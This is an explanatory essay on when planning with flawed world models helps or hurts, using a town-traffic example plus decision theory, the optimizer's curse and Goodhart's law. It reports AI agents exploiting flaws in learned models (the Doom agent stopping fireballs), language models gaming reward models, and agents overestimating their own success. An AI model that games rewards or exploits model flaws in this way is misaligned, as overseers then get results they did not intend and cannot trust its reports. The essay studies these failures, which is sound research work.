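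A plan doesn't always take resources away from the effects it ignores. If two of the ten crews were idle and the split was (1, 7), the planner could send both to manage traffic and raise true value from 3.65 to 4.38 without taking any crews off the bridges. Some ignored effects improve along with the ones a planner pursues. Shorter queues mean less exhaust for people who live by the junction, and bednets prevent illness in children who would have survived anyway, which a count of deaths leaves out. A planner that ignores effects like these will underestimate the value of its plans and may reject good ones.

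### Diminishing returns

Even random disturbances that are equally likely to add or remove resources can lower value on average. Suppose the value of repairing bridges is the square root of the number of crews doing it, so four crews produce a value of √4 = 2.00. Building the roundabout has an unforeseen side effect that is equally likely to free three more crews for the bridges or take three away. The average number of crews is still four, but the average value falls to (√1 + √7)/2 = 1.82, because losing three crews lowers the value by 1.00 and gaining three raises it by only 0.65.

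If the side effect added or removed only one crew instead of three, the average value would be 1.98, and the loss would be about 0.016 instead of 0.18. For small disturbances, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of their size, so many small disturbances in separate places do much less damage than one big one.

This loss counts against the plan only if the plan adds disturbance that the default would not. If floods and illness will disrupt the bridge crews just as much whether or not the town builds, both options lose the same amount and the comparison doesn't change. When the plan does add disturbance, its foreseen gain can still outweigh the loss. Suppose the roundabout also provides one extra crew for traffic, raising a from 1 to 2, which is worth 0.41. The town is then 0.59 worse off than under the default half the time and 1.06 better off the other half, for an average gain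 of 0.24.

Surprises can even help. If the town can see the result of a trial layout and return to the old one without loss, it keeps the new layout when that adds three crews and goes back to the original four crews when it would lose three. The average value is (2.00 + 2.65)/2 = 2.32, compared with 2.00 if there were no surprise. Surprises also help in activities where one great success matters more than many failures, because a big gain more than makes up for an equally big loss.

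### Why planners leave side effects out

Which effects go unforeseen also depends on what planners pay attention to. In his classic paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave five reasons why actions have unforeseen effects. People may lack knowledge, or make errors such as assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the intended result so badly that they don't consider other effects, or feel that their basic values require an action whatever its consequences. Predictions can also change what they predict. If the town announces that the new roundabout will have no queues, the announcement may attract enough drivers to create them. Merton warned against assuming that unforeseen effects are undesirable. But a planner who wants a project to go ahead has less reason to look for its costs than for its benefits,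 so more of the unforeseen effects are likely to be bad.

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) describes a related problem that automated planners can have. It defines a side effect as any real change that a plan causes and the goal didn't explicitly ask for, so side effects can be good or bad. In the past, the same people often built a planner's model by hand and wrote its goal. Someone who had to describe a room to a robot, object by object, would probably notice a vase in the robot's way. If the planner learns its model from data, nobody has to describe the room, and the person who writes the goal may never think of the vase.

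Klassen and colleagues describe several other ways a goal can be incomplete. The person may know about the vase but not know that the model has a term for it, or may misunderstand what the model's terms refer to. If the model has no term for the vase, the person can't directly include its safety in the goal. The model may also wrongly represent the robot as unable to break the vase, so the person sees no need to rule this out. People without training may expect the planner to have common sense and know, for example, that it shouldn't injure anyone. In most of these cases, a learned model contributes to an error in the objective. Their position paper doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

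A planner with a detailed model can also find side effects that the person who set the goal never considered. Klassen and colleagues describe a simulated truck whose only goal is to reach a factory. It leaks oil as it drives, and the trail blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. Because the model includes oil and its effects, a planner can have the truck clean up a few patches to let the animals through. The researchers put the oil into this model by hand, so the example doesn't show that a learned model would include it.

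One method they discuss is to choose the plan that changes the fewest facts about the world besides those in the goal. Like the penalty in Shah and colleagues' toy-train simulation, this method treats good and bad changes alike. If an old oil spill blocked the beaver's path, a truck that happened to clear it on the way to the factory would incur the same kind of penalty as one that caused a new spill.

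## When does planning with a poor model beat leaving things alone?

If a town trusts a worthless traffic model, it in effect picks a junction design at random. This does harm if a random design would make the junction worse on average. The town can avoid that harm if it knows the model is worthless, because it can then ignore the model and leave the junction alone.

The main argument for planning with imperfect models applies to models of any quality. Acting on the planner's model is on average at least as good as the default if the planner's objective is correct, the default is among its options, and its beliefs are calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often things happen.

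### The proof

Let m be the model's output in a particular case, such as a list of forty predicted delays, and let G(a) be the true gain from choosing option a over the default. E[G(a) | m] is the average of G(a) across all cases in which the model outputs m. A calibrated planner's estimates equal these averages.

1. When the model shows m, the planner picks the option with the highest average, so it gains maxₐ E[G(a) | m] on average in such cases.
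2. For any fixed option b, maxₐ E[G(a) | m] ≥ E[G(b) | m], because b is one of the options the planner could have picked.
3. Averaging over everything the model might show gives E[maxₐ E[G(a) | m]] ≥ E[G(b)]. If b is the default, the right-hand side is zero.

The average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set a different tax regime in each American state. It can do at least as well as a government that must use one regime everywhere, because it could still choose the same regime for every state. The planner gains from the model only if it would sometimes act differently depending on the model's output.

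The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the proof to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by L. J. Savage. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to planners who are unsure what they have observed.

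Good's version shows only that free information is worth having according to the planner's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Torsell explains that one of Hosiasson's two arguments assumes that the planner's probabilities equal the actual frequencies of events. That assumption is needed to show that better-informed planners actually gain at least as much over a series of bets, rather than just expect to.

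### How accurate is accurate enough?

Suppose the town is considering a design that will either save or lose 100 hours a day compared with the default. Such designs work 40% of the time, so building it untested would lose 20 hours a day on average. The town first runs a traffic model that gives the right answer with probability q, whether the design is good or bad.

Suppose a hundred such towns have forty good designs and sixty bad ones, and each town builds only if the model gives a favourable result. If q is 0.7, they build 28 good designs and 18 bad ones, gaining 2,800 hours and losing 1,800, for an average gain of 10 hours per town. If q is 0.55, they build 22 good designs and 27 bad ones, for an average loss of 5 hours per town.

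| Accuracy of the model, q | Chance the design works after a favourable result | Average gain from following the model | Average gain for a town that knows q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | −5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 61% | +10 | +10 |
| 0.9 | 86% | +30 | +30 |
| 1.0 | 100% | +40 | +40 |

A town that knows its model is right only 55% of the time doesn't build even after a favourable result, so it gains and loses nothing. At 70%, using the model is worth giving up at most 10 hours a day. About 39% of the designs that towns build at this accuracy still do harm.

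For a plan that succeeds with probability p, gains g if it succeeds and loses l if it fails, following a favourable result beats the default if

q > (1 − p)l / (pg + (1 − p)l)

If failure would waste 400 hours instead of 100, the model has to be right 86% of the time. If success would save as much time as failure would waste, but only one design in a hundred works, it has to be right more than 99% of the time. A model that is accurate enough for routine changes can therefore be dangerous for ambitious ones.

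When pg is larger than (1 − p)l, the plan is worth carrying out without any test, and the model is useful only if an unfavourable result justifies cancelling. This requires q > pg / (pg + (1 − p)l). If success would save 300 hours and failure would lose 100, building untested saves 60 hours on average. The town should then build even if a model that is right less than two-thirds of the time predicts failure.

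### Why two imperfect models often have no ranking

Real models rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose a strict model gives a favourable result for 50% of the designs that would work and 10% of those that would fail, while a lenient model does so for 90% and 50%. The best the town can do with each depends on what failure costs:

| Cost of failure | No model | Strict model | Lenient model |
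|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0 | +14 | +6 |
| 20 hours | +28 | +28 | +30 |

The strict model is right more often overall (74% of the time against 66% for the lenient model), but it is the worse choice when failure does little harm. It is better for deciding to go ahead, because a favourable result from it multiplies the odds that the design works by 5, compared with 1.8 for the lenient model. An unfavourable result divides those odds by 5 if it comes from the lenient model and by only 1.8 if it comes from the strict one, so the lenient model is better for deciding to stop.

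Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) calls one source of information, such as a world model, more informative than another if anyone using the first can do at least as well as they would with the second, whatever the decision. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that this is equivalent to being able to reproduce the second source's results by adding random noise to the first's. For example, randomly reversing 37.5% of the results of a model that is right 70% of the time would make it right 55% of the time, so the 70% model is at least as good as the 55% model for every decision. Adding noise can't turn the strict model into the lenient one or the reverse, so neither is at least as good as the other for every decision.

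Blackwell proved in 1951 that the noisier source is never better, and that the two definitions agree when the world has two possible states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he completed the proof that they agree in general, building on work by Sherman and Stein.

Sometimes one source is best for every decision. Suppose a town council knows that 5% of residents cycle and 20% shop in the centre, and wants to know whether cyclists shop there at the same rate as everyone else or at one other specific rate. It can survey cyclists, non-cyclists, shoppers or non-shoppers. Blackwell's 1951 paper shows that surveying the rarest group, here the cyclists, is at least as good as any mixture of the four, whatever the council uses the answer for.

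But the ranking can fail when there are more than two possible states. Suppose traffic is equally likely to fall, stay level or grow. One survey comes back positive 0%, 50% or 100% of the time in these three cases, and another comes back positive 49%, 50% or 52% of the time. A pair like this is one of Blackwell's examples of such a failure, even though the second survey is nearly useless. The first survey is very informative about whether traffic will fall or grow, but it always leaves the chance that traffic stays level at exactly one third. The second survey changes that chance very slightly, so it is more useful to someone deciding whether to bet on level traffic at exactly fair odds.

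*Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) proposes less demanding rankings that cover more pairs, including for decisions with only two actions. Even these can't rank the strict and lenient models, because which one is better depends on how bad failure would be.

### When the assumptions fail

Overconfidence does harm when it leads the planner to act on a model that is below the accuracy threshold. A town that believes its 55% model is right 70% of the time expects to gain 10 hours per decision but loses 5 on average. If it instead believes a 70% model is right only 55% of the time, it never builds, so it misses a gain of 10 hours but does no harm. Overconfidence does more harm when the stakes are high. If failure means losing 400 hours, a town that believes its 70% model is right 90% of the time loses an average of 44 hours per decision. The planner must also be calibrated about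 the options it picks, which is harder when it picks the highest of many estimates.

Planning can do harm even when every belief is calibrated if the default isn't one of the options. Suppose the council has promised to build one of two designs, each with a 40% chance of working. Its model is right 70% of the time for each design. If the model predicts that at least one will work, the council builds one of those. But 29% of the time the model predicts that both will fail, and the council builds one anyway. On average it loses 0.8 hours a day, whereas a council free to build neither would gain 15.4.

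Other people can also react to what a planner knows. Ahmed and Salow point out that Good's proof assumes that making an observation doesn't affect anything the success of the available actions depends on. Suppose a flood is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and will leave the town it hits with one repair crew and the other with nine. As before, the value of repairs is the square root of the number of crews. If the towns agree beforehand to share equally, each gets five crews, worth 2.24. But if one town is known to have a perfect flood forecast, the other refuses to share, because it realises that its neighbour will offer only if the flood is going to hit the neighbour. Each town's average then falls to (√1 + √9)/2 = 2.00, so even the town with the forecast would be better off if the forecast had never existed.

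A planner may also be sure of something false because its model cannot represent the truth. Suppose success gains 100 hours and failure loses 500, so the town should build only if the chance of success is above 83%. The engineer takes several traffic counts, each right 70% of the time, and the model treats them as independent. But the engineer took them all during the same school holiday and they share the same error, so ten counts give no more evidence than one.

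After one favourable count, the town puts the chance of success at 61% and rightly does nothing. After three, it puts the chance at 89% and builds, but the true chance is still 61%, so the town loses 135 hours on average. More data makes the plan worse because the model doesn't allow for counts that share an error. According to Ahmed and Salow, the economist John Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that Good's theorem can also fail for people who take signals at face value, forget things, think wishfully or fail to imagine some of the possibilities.

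Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for someone with none of these faults. They imagine a clock with one hand, no markings and sixty possible positions. A glance reveals the position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. If it is at 52, you learn that it is at 51, 52 or 53, two of which are odd. Looking therefore always makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" seem twice as likely as the right one. If you could pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is odd, or for a similar bet on even, you would buy neither without looking, but you would buy the losing bet after looking.

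The example works only if you don't know exactly what you have learned. If you knew that your evidence was "52, 53 or 54", you could work out that the hand must be at 53. Some philosophers deny that people can be this uncertain about their own evidence. Others would say that a glance makes the middle position much more likely than its neighbours, in which case looking helps.

The theorem also assumes that the planner has one definite probability for each event. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible existing decision rules, the theorem doesn't hold for planners with imprecise beliefs. This matters for the uncertainty Greaves describes, in which a planner has a set of probability estimates for an event.

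### How well do language models predict their own success?

Calibration is the easiest of these assumptions to test. Researchers have asked language models to predict whether they will complete a task, then checked the predictions against the results.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, turned this into a series of bets much like the town's. They offered each model nine coding contracts, one after another. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if its code worked and lost a dollar if it didn't. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. On average, a model would therefore earn nothing by accepting every contract or by declining every one, and 50 cents a contract if it knew in advance which tasks it could solve.

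All the models kept overestimating their chances of success, even after repeated failures. Their choices were close to rational given their stated estimates. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from accepting most contracts to accepting about half, and its profits rose, although it became no better at predicting which tasks it could do.

Overconfidence wiped out GPT-4.1's potential gains but caused no loss, because it could do half the tasks. Overconfidence does more harm when tasks are harder. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a hundred difficult software tasks. They also asked agents built on the same models for forecasts, some made before the work began and others after seeing the finished code.

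| Model | Tasks completed | Average forecast before | Average forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% |

If these tasks had carried Barkan and colleagues' stakes, a Gemini agent that accepted all of them would have lost 56 cents per task.

Seeing the finished code didn't clearly help. Forecasts made afterwards were slightly worse at separating successes from failures for all three models, though the differences were within the margin of error. In one task, an agent put the chance of success at 45% beforehand and correctly named the main risk. An agent that reviewed the plausible-looking result put the chance at 82%, but the code failed. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only planners that weigh new information correctly.

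Rescaling can easily correct the average level of such forecasts. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's later forecasts to fit actual outcomes, the average gap between stated and actual success rates fell from 42 percentage points to 1. But rescaling adds no information about which tasks will succeed. GPT's forecasts ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a success gained as much as a failure lost, an agent using rescaled forecasts this weak would probably decline most tasks, so it would gain or lose little.

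Stronger models may be less overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared the large model GLM-5.2 with two small ones on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small models by 22 to 41. All three lowered their forecasts on the harder set of tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 attempts. However, Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they could do, except for the Claude models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found no detectable advantage for frontier models in predicting their own tendencies, though it tested predictions of behaviour, not of success at tasks.

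Badly calibrated forecasts can still be useful for choosing among tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its forecasts implied that it would settle 62% of the 87 suitable for the test, but it settled 9 (10%). Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap, since it would tend to choose those whose difficulty it had underestimated. Even so, its forecast was higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure 71% of the time.

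Suppose each attempt subtracts one point and each solution adds five. Trying all 87 would lose 42 points overall. Trying only the 17 to which the model gave at least a 75% chance would gain 3, because it solved four of them. That small gain could easily be luck, since there were so few successes and some were closely related. A planner would also have to know from past results that when the model gives a chance of at least 75%, the real chance is closer to 24%.

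Training can build some of this correction into the model. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded a small agent for stating confidence that matched its eventual results in two text-based simulated environments. Its confidence became a usable early warning of failure, and it completed as many tasks as before. Tests in a simulated online shop were inconclusive because the agent seldom succeeded there. The agent mostly got better at recognising which tasks it would fail. This helps an agent decide whether to start a task but is less useful for noticing that a particular attempt is going wrong.

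## Does searching harder through a flawed model make the outcome worse?

So far, the town has mostly tested one or two designs at a time, but it has forty, and software could generate thousands more. The town would then build the one with the highest predicted gain. The more designs it searches, the more chances there are that it will choose one because the model overestimates its gain. Whether a planner with a flawed model should therefore consider fewer options depends on what the model's errors are like.

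### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average). Suppose three designs are all truly worth zero, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the model overestimates the chosen design by 0.85 on average. With thirty such designs, the average overestimate is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

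The search does no damage in this example, because all the designs are equally good. If they differ, the search starts to pay and the disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three designs, each truly better than the next by the same amount. If the amount is one unit, picking the highest estimate finds the best design 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. If it is two units, the figures are 92% and 0.21. (The original paper put the two disappointments at 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in the simulation.)

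Now suppose the true values of many designs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's errors have the same distribution and are independent of the true values.

| Designs searched | Estimate for the best-looking design | Its real value | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 40 | 3.06 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

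When the search grows from 10 designs to 1,000, the gap between the chosen design's estimated and real value more than doubles, but so does its real value. On average, a high estimate is half real value and half error, however high it is.

The general formula for normally distributed values and errors is

real value of the chosen option = ρ × mₙ × σ

where ρ is the correlation between estimates and true values, mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables, and σ is the standard deviation of the true values. To derive it, let s be the standard deviation of the estimates. The highest of n estimates averages s × mₙ above the mean. An option whose estimate is u above the mean has a true value that averages (ρσ/s) × u above the mean. Multiplying the two cancels s. In the table, ρ is 0.71, m₁₀ is 1.54 and m₁₀₀₀ is 3.24.

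A longer search gives a better result on average when ρ is positive, and a worse one only when ρ is negative. It can also make up for a poor model. The highest-scoring of 1,000 designs under a model with a correlation of 0.47 is worth about as much as the best of ten under a perfect model. But the gain grows slowly, only about doubling when the search covers a hundred times as many designs.

### Comparing the winner with the default

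The optimizer's curse can do harm when a planner compares an inflated estimate with a default whose value is well known. Suppose thirty years of tuning have made the present junction 1.5 units better than the average new design. The design with the highest estimate out of ten has an average estimate of 2.18, so it looks like an improvement, but it is worth only 1.09 on average. A town that always builds its top design therefore loses an average of 0.41 by replacing the junction. If it searches 1,000 designs, it gains an average of 0.79, so searching longer improves the outcome in this case.

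Smith and Winkler recommend starting from how good such options usually are and moving only part of the way towards each estimate. In the example, the right fraction is one half. Halving every estimate keeps the designs in the same order but changes how they compare with the default. The highest of the ten estimates now averages 1.09, so the town usually keeps its junction and builds only when a design's original estimate is above 3. This correction makes the planner calibrated about the option it picks, which the proof in the previous section requires.

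To find the right fraction, the planner must know how much of the variation in its estimates is error. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's article and a similar one published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole group of options to work out how far to correct each estimate.

### When some estimates are much less reliable than others

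*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that the correction can also change which option ranks first if errors differ in size. Suppose a careful study with an error of 0.5 gives one design a score of 2, and a rough guess with an error of 3 gives another a score of 4. If true values have a standard deviation of 1, the corrected estimates are 1.6 and 0.4, so the design with the lower score is the better choice.

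A longer search can then make the outcome worse. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for 90% of designs but 5 for the 10% with unusual layouts, and the town uses every score without adjusting for the model's likely error.

| Designs searched | Top score | Real value of the top-scoring design |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 5.5 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 12.8 | 0.49 |

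The town does better with ten designs than with forty, even though every estimate is unbiased. With a hundred designs or more, the highest-scoring design nearly always has an unusual layout, and among unusual layouts a higher score is only weak evidence of a better design. Because it is still some evidence, the outcome improves slightly at the largest numbers of designs.

A design that scores 2 is worth 1.45 on average, and one that scores 5 is worth only 0.20. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) similarly argue that extreme success by people and firms can depend so much on luck that it is a worse sign of ability than moderate success.

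Instead of stopping early, the town can shrink the model's estimates more for layouts the model handles badly, if it can tell which those are. Searching longer then helps again. If the town knows only the overall pattern of errors, it can still look for a design that scores about 2.5, the score with the highest average true value (1.60). Among a thousand designs, this is worth over three times as much as picking the top scorer.

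### Heavy-tailed error

Errors are heavy-tailed if very large ones are far more common than under a normal distribution. With such errors, extreme scores can become almost worthless as evidence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a score that is the sum of a true value and an error, and prove a result about options that score above a threshold t. They assume that:

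- the true value has a finite average and is independent of the error;
- the error is "subexponential", which roughly means that when two such errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost certainly huge by itself;
- the chance of a true value above t, divided by the chance of an error above t, shrinks faster than 1/tᵖ for some p greater than 1.

As the threshold t rises, the average true value of the options above it then falls back to the average of all options. A design that scores 1,000 has either an enormous true value or an enormous error, and the error is far more likely. To reach that score, a design worth 1 needs an error of 999 and a design worth 0 needs an error of 1,000. When the error distribution has a heavy tail, these two errors are almost equally likely, so the better design is barely more likely to score 1,000.

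A model of competing firms in Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), *When More Selection is Worse*, shows how quickly this happens. Half the firms have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0, and performance is skill plus luck. The table shows the share of skilled firms among those that perform above a threshold. In the heavy-tailed column, luck follows Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom.

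| Threshold | Normally distributed luck | Heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

Denrell and colleagues prove that the share returns to 50% if and only if luck is "long-tailed", a slightly narrower category than heavy-tailed. Tails somewhat fatter than those of a normal distribution aren't enough. If luck follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1, for example, the share levels off at about 73%.

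Denrell and colleagues also simulated fifty firms, removing the worst-performing tenth in each period and replacing it with new firms. When each firm kept its initial heavy-tailed luck, the share of skilled firms rose and then fell back almost to one half, and firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than those that had survived 20. When firms drew new luck every period, the share kept rising, and the paper proves that this holds for any continuous distribution of luck. A planner who runs the same traffic model again repeats its error, just as the firms in the first simulation kept their luck. Trying out the layout with cones is like drawing new luck, because the trial's errors are unrelated to the model's.

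Falling back to the average is harmful only if the default is better than average. If the town's current junction is 1.5 units better than the average new design, a town misled by heavy-tailed errors loses about 1.5. If gridlock has made the junction one unit worse than the average design, the same town gains about 1, although it could have gained as much by picking a design at random. Kwa and colleagues write about language models trained to score highly on a reward model, which is a learned measure of human approval. The average in their theorem is how well the language model did before this training, so in their worst case it does no better or worse afterward.

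### Are real errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 pieces of text from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests that its errors weren't heavy-tailed. Scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret. The researchers also used an automated search to look for text with very high scores. The highest score they found was 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output. They couldn't search every possible text, so extreme errors may still exist.

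Even without heavy-tailed errors, searching harder through a reward model can make the outcome worse. Earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that heavily optimising against small reward models eventually lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors weren't independent of the true values. They proved that true value keeps rising when errors have thin enough tails, but the proof assumes this independence and that true values have no upper limit.

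Kwa and colleagues give an example in which independence fails. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The model is exactly right about options worth more than 1 or less than −1, but its estimates of the rest have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the options with extreme scores are then ordinary ones with large errors, because excellent options are rarer and the model never exaggerates their value. As the search gets harder, the average true value of the highest scorers approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, even though much better options exist. The limit is 1 because an option worth 1 needs a smaller error to reach a high score than one worth 0, and with normal errors the smaller error becomes overwhelmingly more likely as the score rises.

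Developers often penalise a language model for departing too far from its original behaviour. This penalty may not help if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a system behaves normally 999 times in 1,000, and the other time does something the reward model overrates by a million points. Its average score rises by about 1,000, but its behaviour has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a system can reach any average score while staying as close as you like to its original behaviour.

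### Errors at the extremes

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. There are four common versions:

- Regressional: choosing high scores also selects for error, as in the optimizer's curse.
- Extremal: the measure tracks true value in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones.
- Causal: raising the measure doesn't raise the value that used to accompany it. Junctions with fresh paint may have fewer accidents because careful towns repaint often, in which case painting a dangerous junction won't make it safe.
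- Adversarial: somebody else exploits the measure, such as a contractor who tailors a bad design to the town's traffic model.

Extremal errors are especially dangerous for a planner that searches hard, because the search leads it away from the cases where anyone has checked the model. Suppose widening the approach roads by x metres actually saves 10x − x² hours a day, where the x² is subtracted because very wide roads attract more traffic. The engineer only has data on widenings of up to 2 metres, where the saving is close to 8x, and the model uses 8x for larger widenings too.

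| Widest option searched | Predicted saving | True saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 16 | 16 |
| 5 metres | 40 | 25 |
| 10 metres | 80 | 0 |
| 12 metres | 96 | −24 |

Searching up to 5 metres improves the outcome, but searching up to 12 metres makes it worse. Unlike in the heavy-tailed case, the outcome can fall below the average of the options.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith cautions that extremal Goodhart isn't a conclusive argument. It shows that a measure can diverge from true value at the extremes, but not that it must, or that the result must be bad. For example, if the true saving were 10x − 0.1x², the 12-metre widening would be the best option and would save 106 hours. A model that extended the trend from small widenings would be only slightly wrong about that saving.

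### An agent that found a flaw in its model

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a version of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. One neural network learned to compress each frame of the game into a short list of numbers. A second network learned to predict the next list and whether the player was about to die. The agent then practised inside these predictions instead of in the real game.

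In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, an agent trained inside a learned model of a video game found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting during some runs. In other runs, it made their fireballs vanish after they were fired. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that an agent trained this way can easily find a policy that looks good under the model but fails in reality, usually because it leads to situations unlike those in the model's training data. Their agent also had access to the model's internal state, not just the picture a player would see.

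Ha and Schmidhuber (*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, 2018) added randomness to the model's predictions to make its flaws harder to exploit. The noise made the simulation harder, but a trick that depended on one precise mistake no longer worked reliably. Agents that did well in a more random simulation generally did better in the normal setting.

The world model in this experiment was small and is now eight years old. Researchers have since built much stronger systems that plan or train with learned models, including MuZero, which mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. So a planner can search hard through an imperfect model and still do very well, at least in games.

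### Must every imperfect model be exploitable?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this kind of failure into a definition and asks when it is avoidable. It considers tasks with finitely many states and actions. A world model T gives the probability of each next state after each action, and J_T(π) is the total reward that policy π would earn on average if T were true, with later rewards counting for less. Two world models T and T′, one of which may be the real world, are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

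J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In other words, the two models rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy close enough to it. Policies can involve chance, such as extending the green light with probability 0.7, and two policies are close if these probabilities differ only slightly. On such a set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

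Under each model, a policy's value rises fastest when the policy changes in a particular direction. If these directions differ anywhere in the open subset, some small change to the policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other. The policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. The paper proves that if the directions agree everywhere in the subset, the models rank all policies identically, even those outside it.

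If two models rank policies differently, the theorem guarantees that every open subset of policies, however small, contains a pair that they rank in strictly opposite orders, not just a pair that is tied in one model. Excluding bad policies therefore doesn't eliminate reversals, because the theorem still holds for the set of policies whose value is within any fixed margin of the best. But if that set is defined by real-world value, choosing the wrong policy from a reversed pair reduces value by at most the margin.

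The definition follows an earlier definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues, in which the world model stays fixed and two objectives rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that whenever a wrong world model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong objective could reverse it too. The converse isn't always true. For instance, if the reward depends only on which action the planner takes, a wrong world model can't reverse the ranking of two policies that each repeat a single action, although a wrong objective can.

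The two problems also differ when there are only finitely many policies, such as forty fixed signal plans. Under mild conditions, every objective then has a different, non-trivial substitute that never reverses the order of two policies. The paper shows that the same conditions don't guarantee such a substitute for world models. It presents this as bad news, but in its counterexample, a task with three policies, no safe but different model exists because every possible world model ranks the policies in the same, correct order. It is still not known exactly when finite sets are safe.

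The theorem shows only that the model ranks some pair of plans in the wrong order. A traffic model that wrongly ranks the seventeenth-best design above the sixteenth is exploitable, but a town using it may still build the best of the forty designs. The chosen plan does harm only if the model wrongly ranks it above the default.

The size of a reversal matters too, and the paper says small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a serious safety concern. A reversal of a given size means that one model prefers the first policy by that amount and the other prefers the second by at least as much. The paper gives two examples in which a policy's value can be at most 10. In one, the two models' predictions differ by up to 81 percentage points after a single action, but the worst reversal is only 0.66. In the other, the predictions differ by less, up to 64 points, but the worst reversal is larger, at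 4.35. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", within which no reversal can exceed a chosen size.

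## How does model error limit how far ahead a plan is useful?

A town's traffic model may predict the next hour at a junction well and the next month badly, because each hour's prediction starts from the previous one and carries over its errors. The faster these errors build up, the shorter the period the town can usefully plan for.

### From the model's error to the plan's loss

Suppose the model misjudges every policy by at most e. If V(π) is the true value of a policy π and V̂(π) is the model's estimate, the two differ by no more than e. Let π* be the best policy and π₁ the one the model ranks first. Then

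V(π*) ≤ V̂(π*) + e ≤ V̂(π₁) + e ≤ V(π₁) + 2e

The first and last steps use the limit on the model's error, and the middle step holds because π₁ has the highest estimate. The planner's choice is therefore at most 2e worse than the best policy, and also at most 2e worse than the default if the default was one of the options. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) and *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) prove this for planners that act over many steps.

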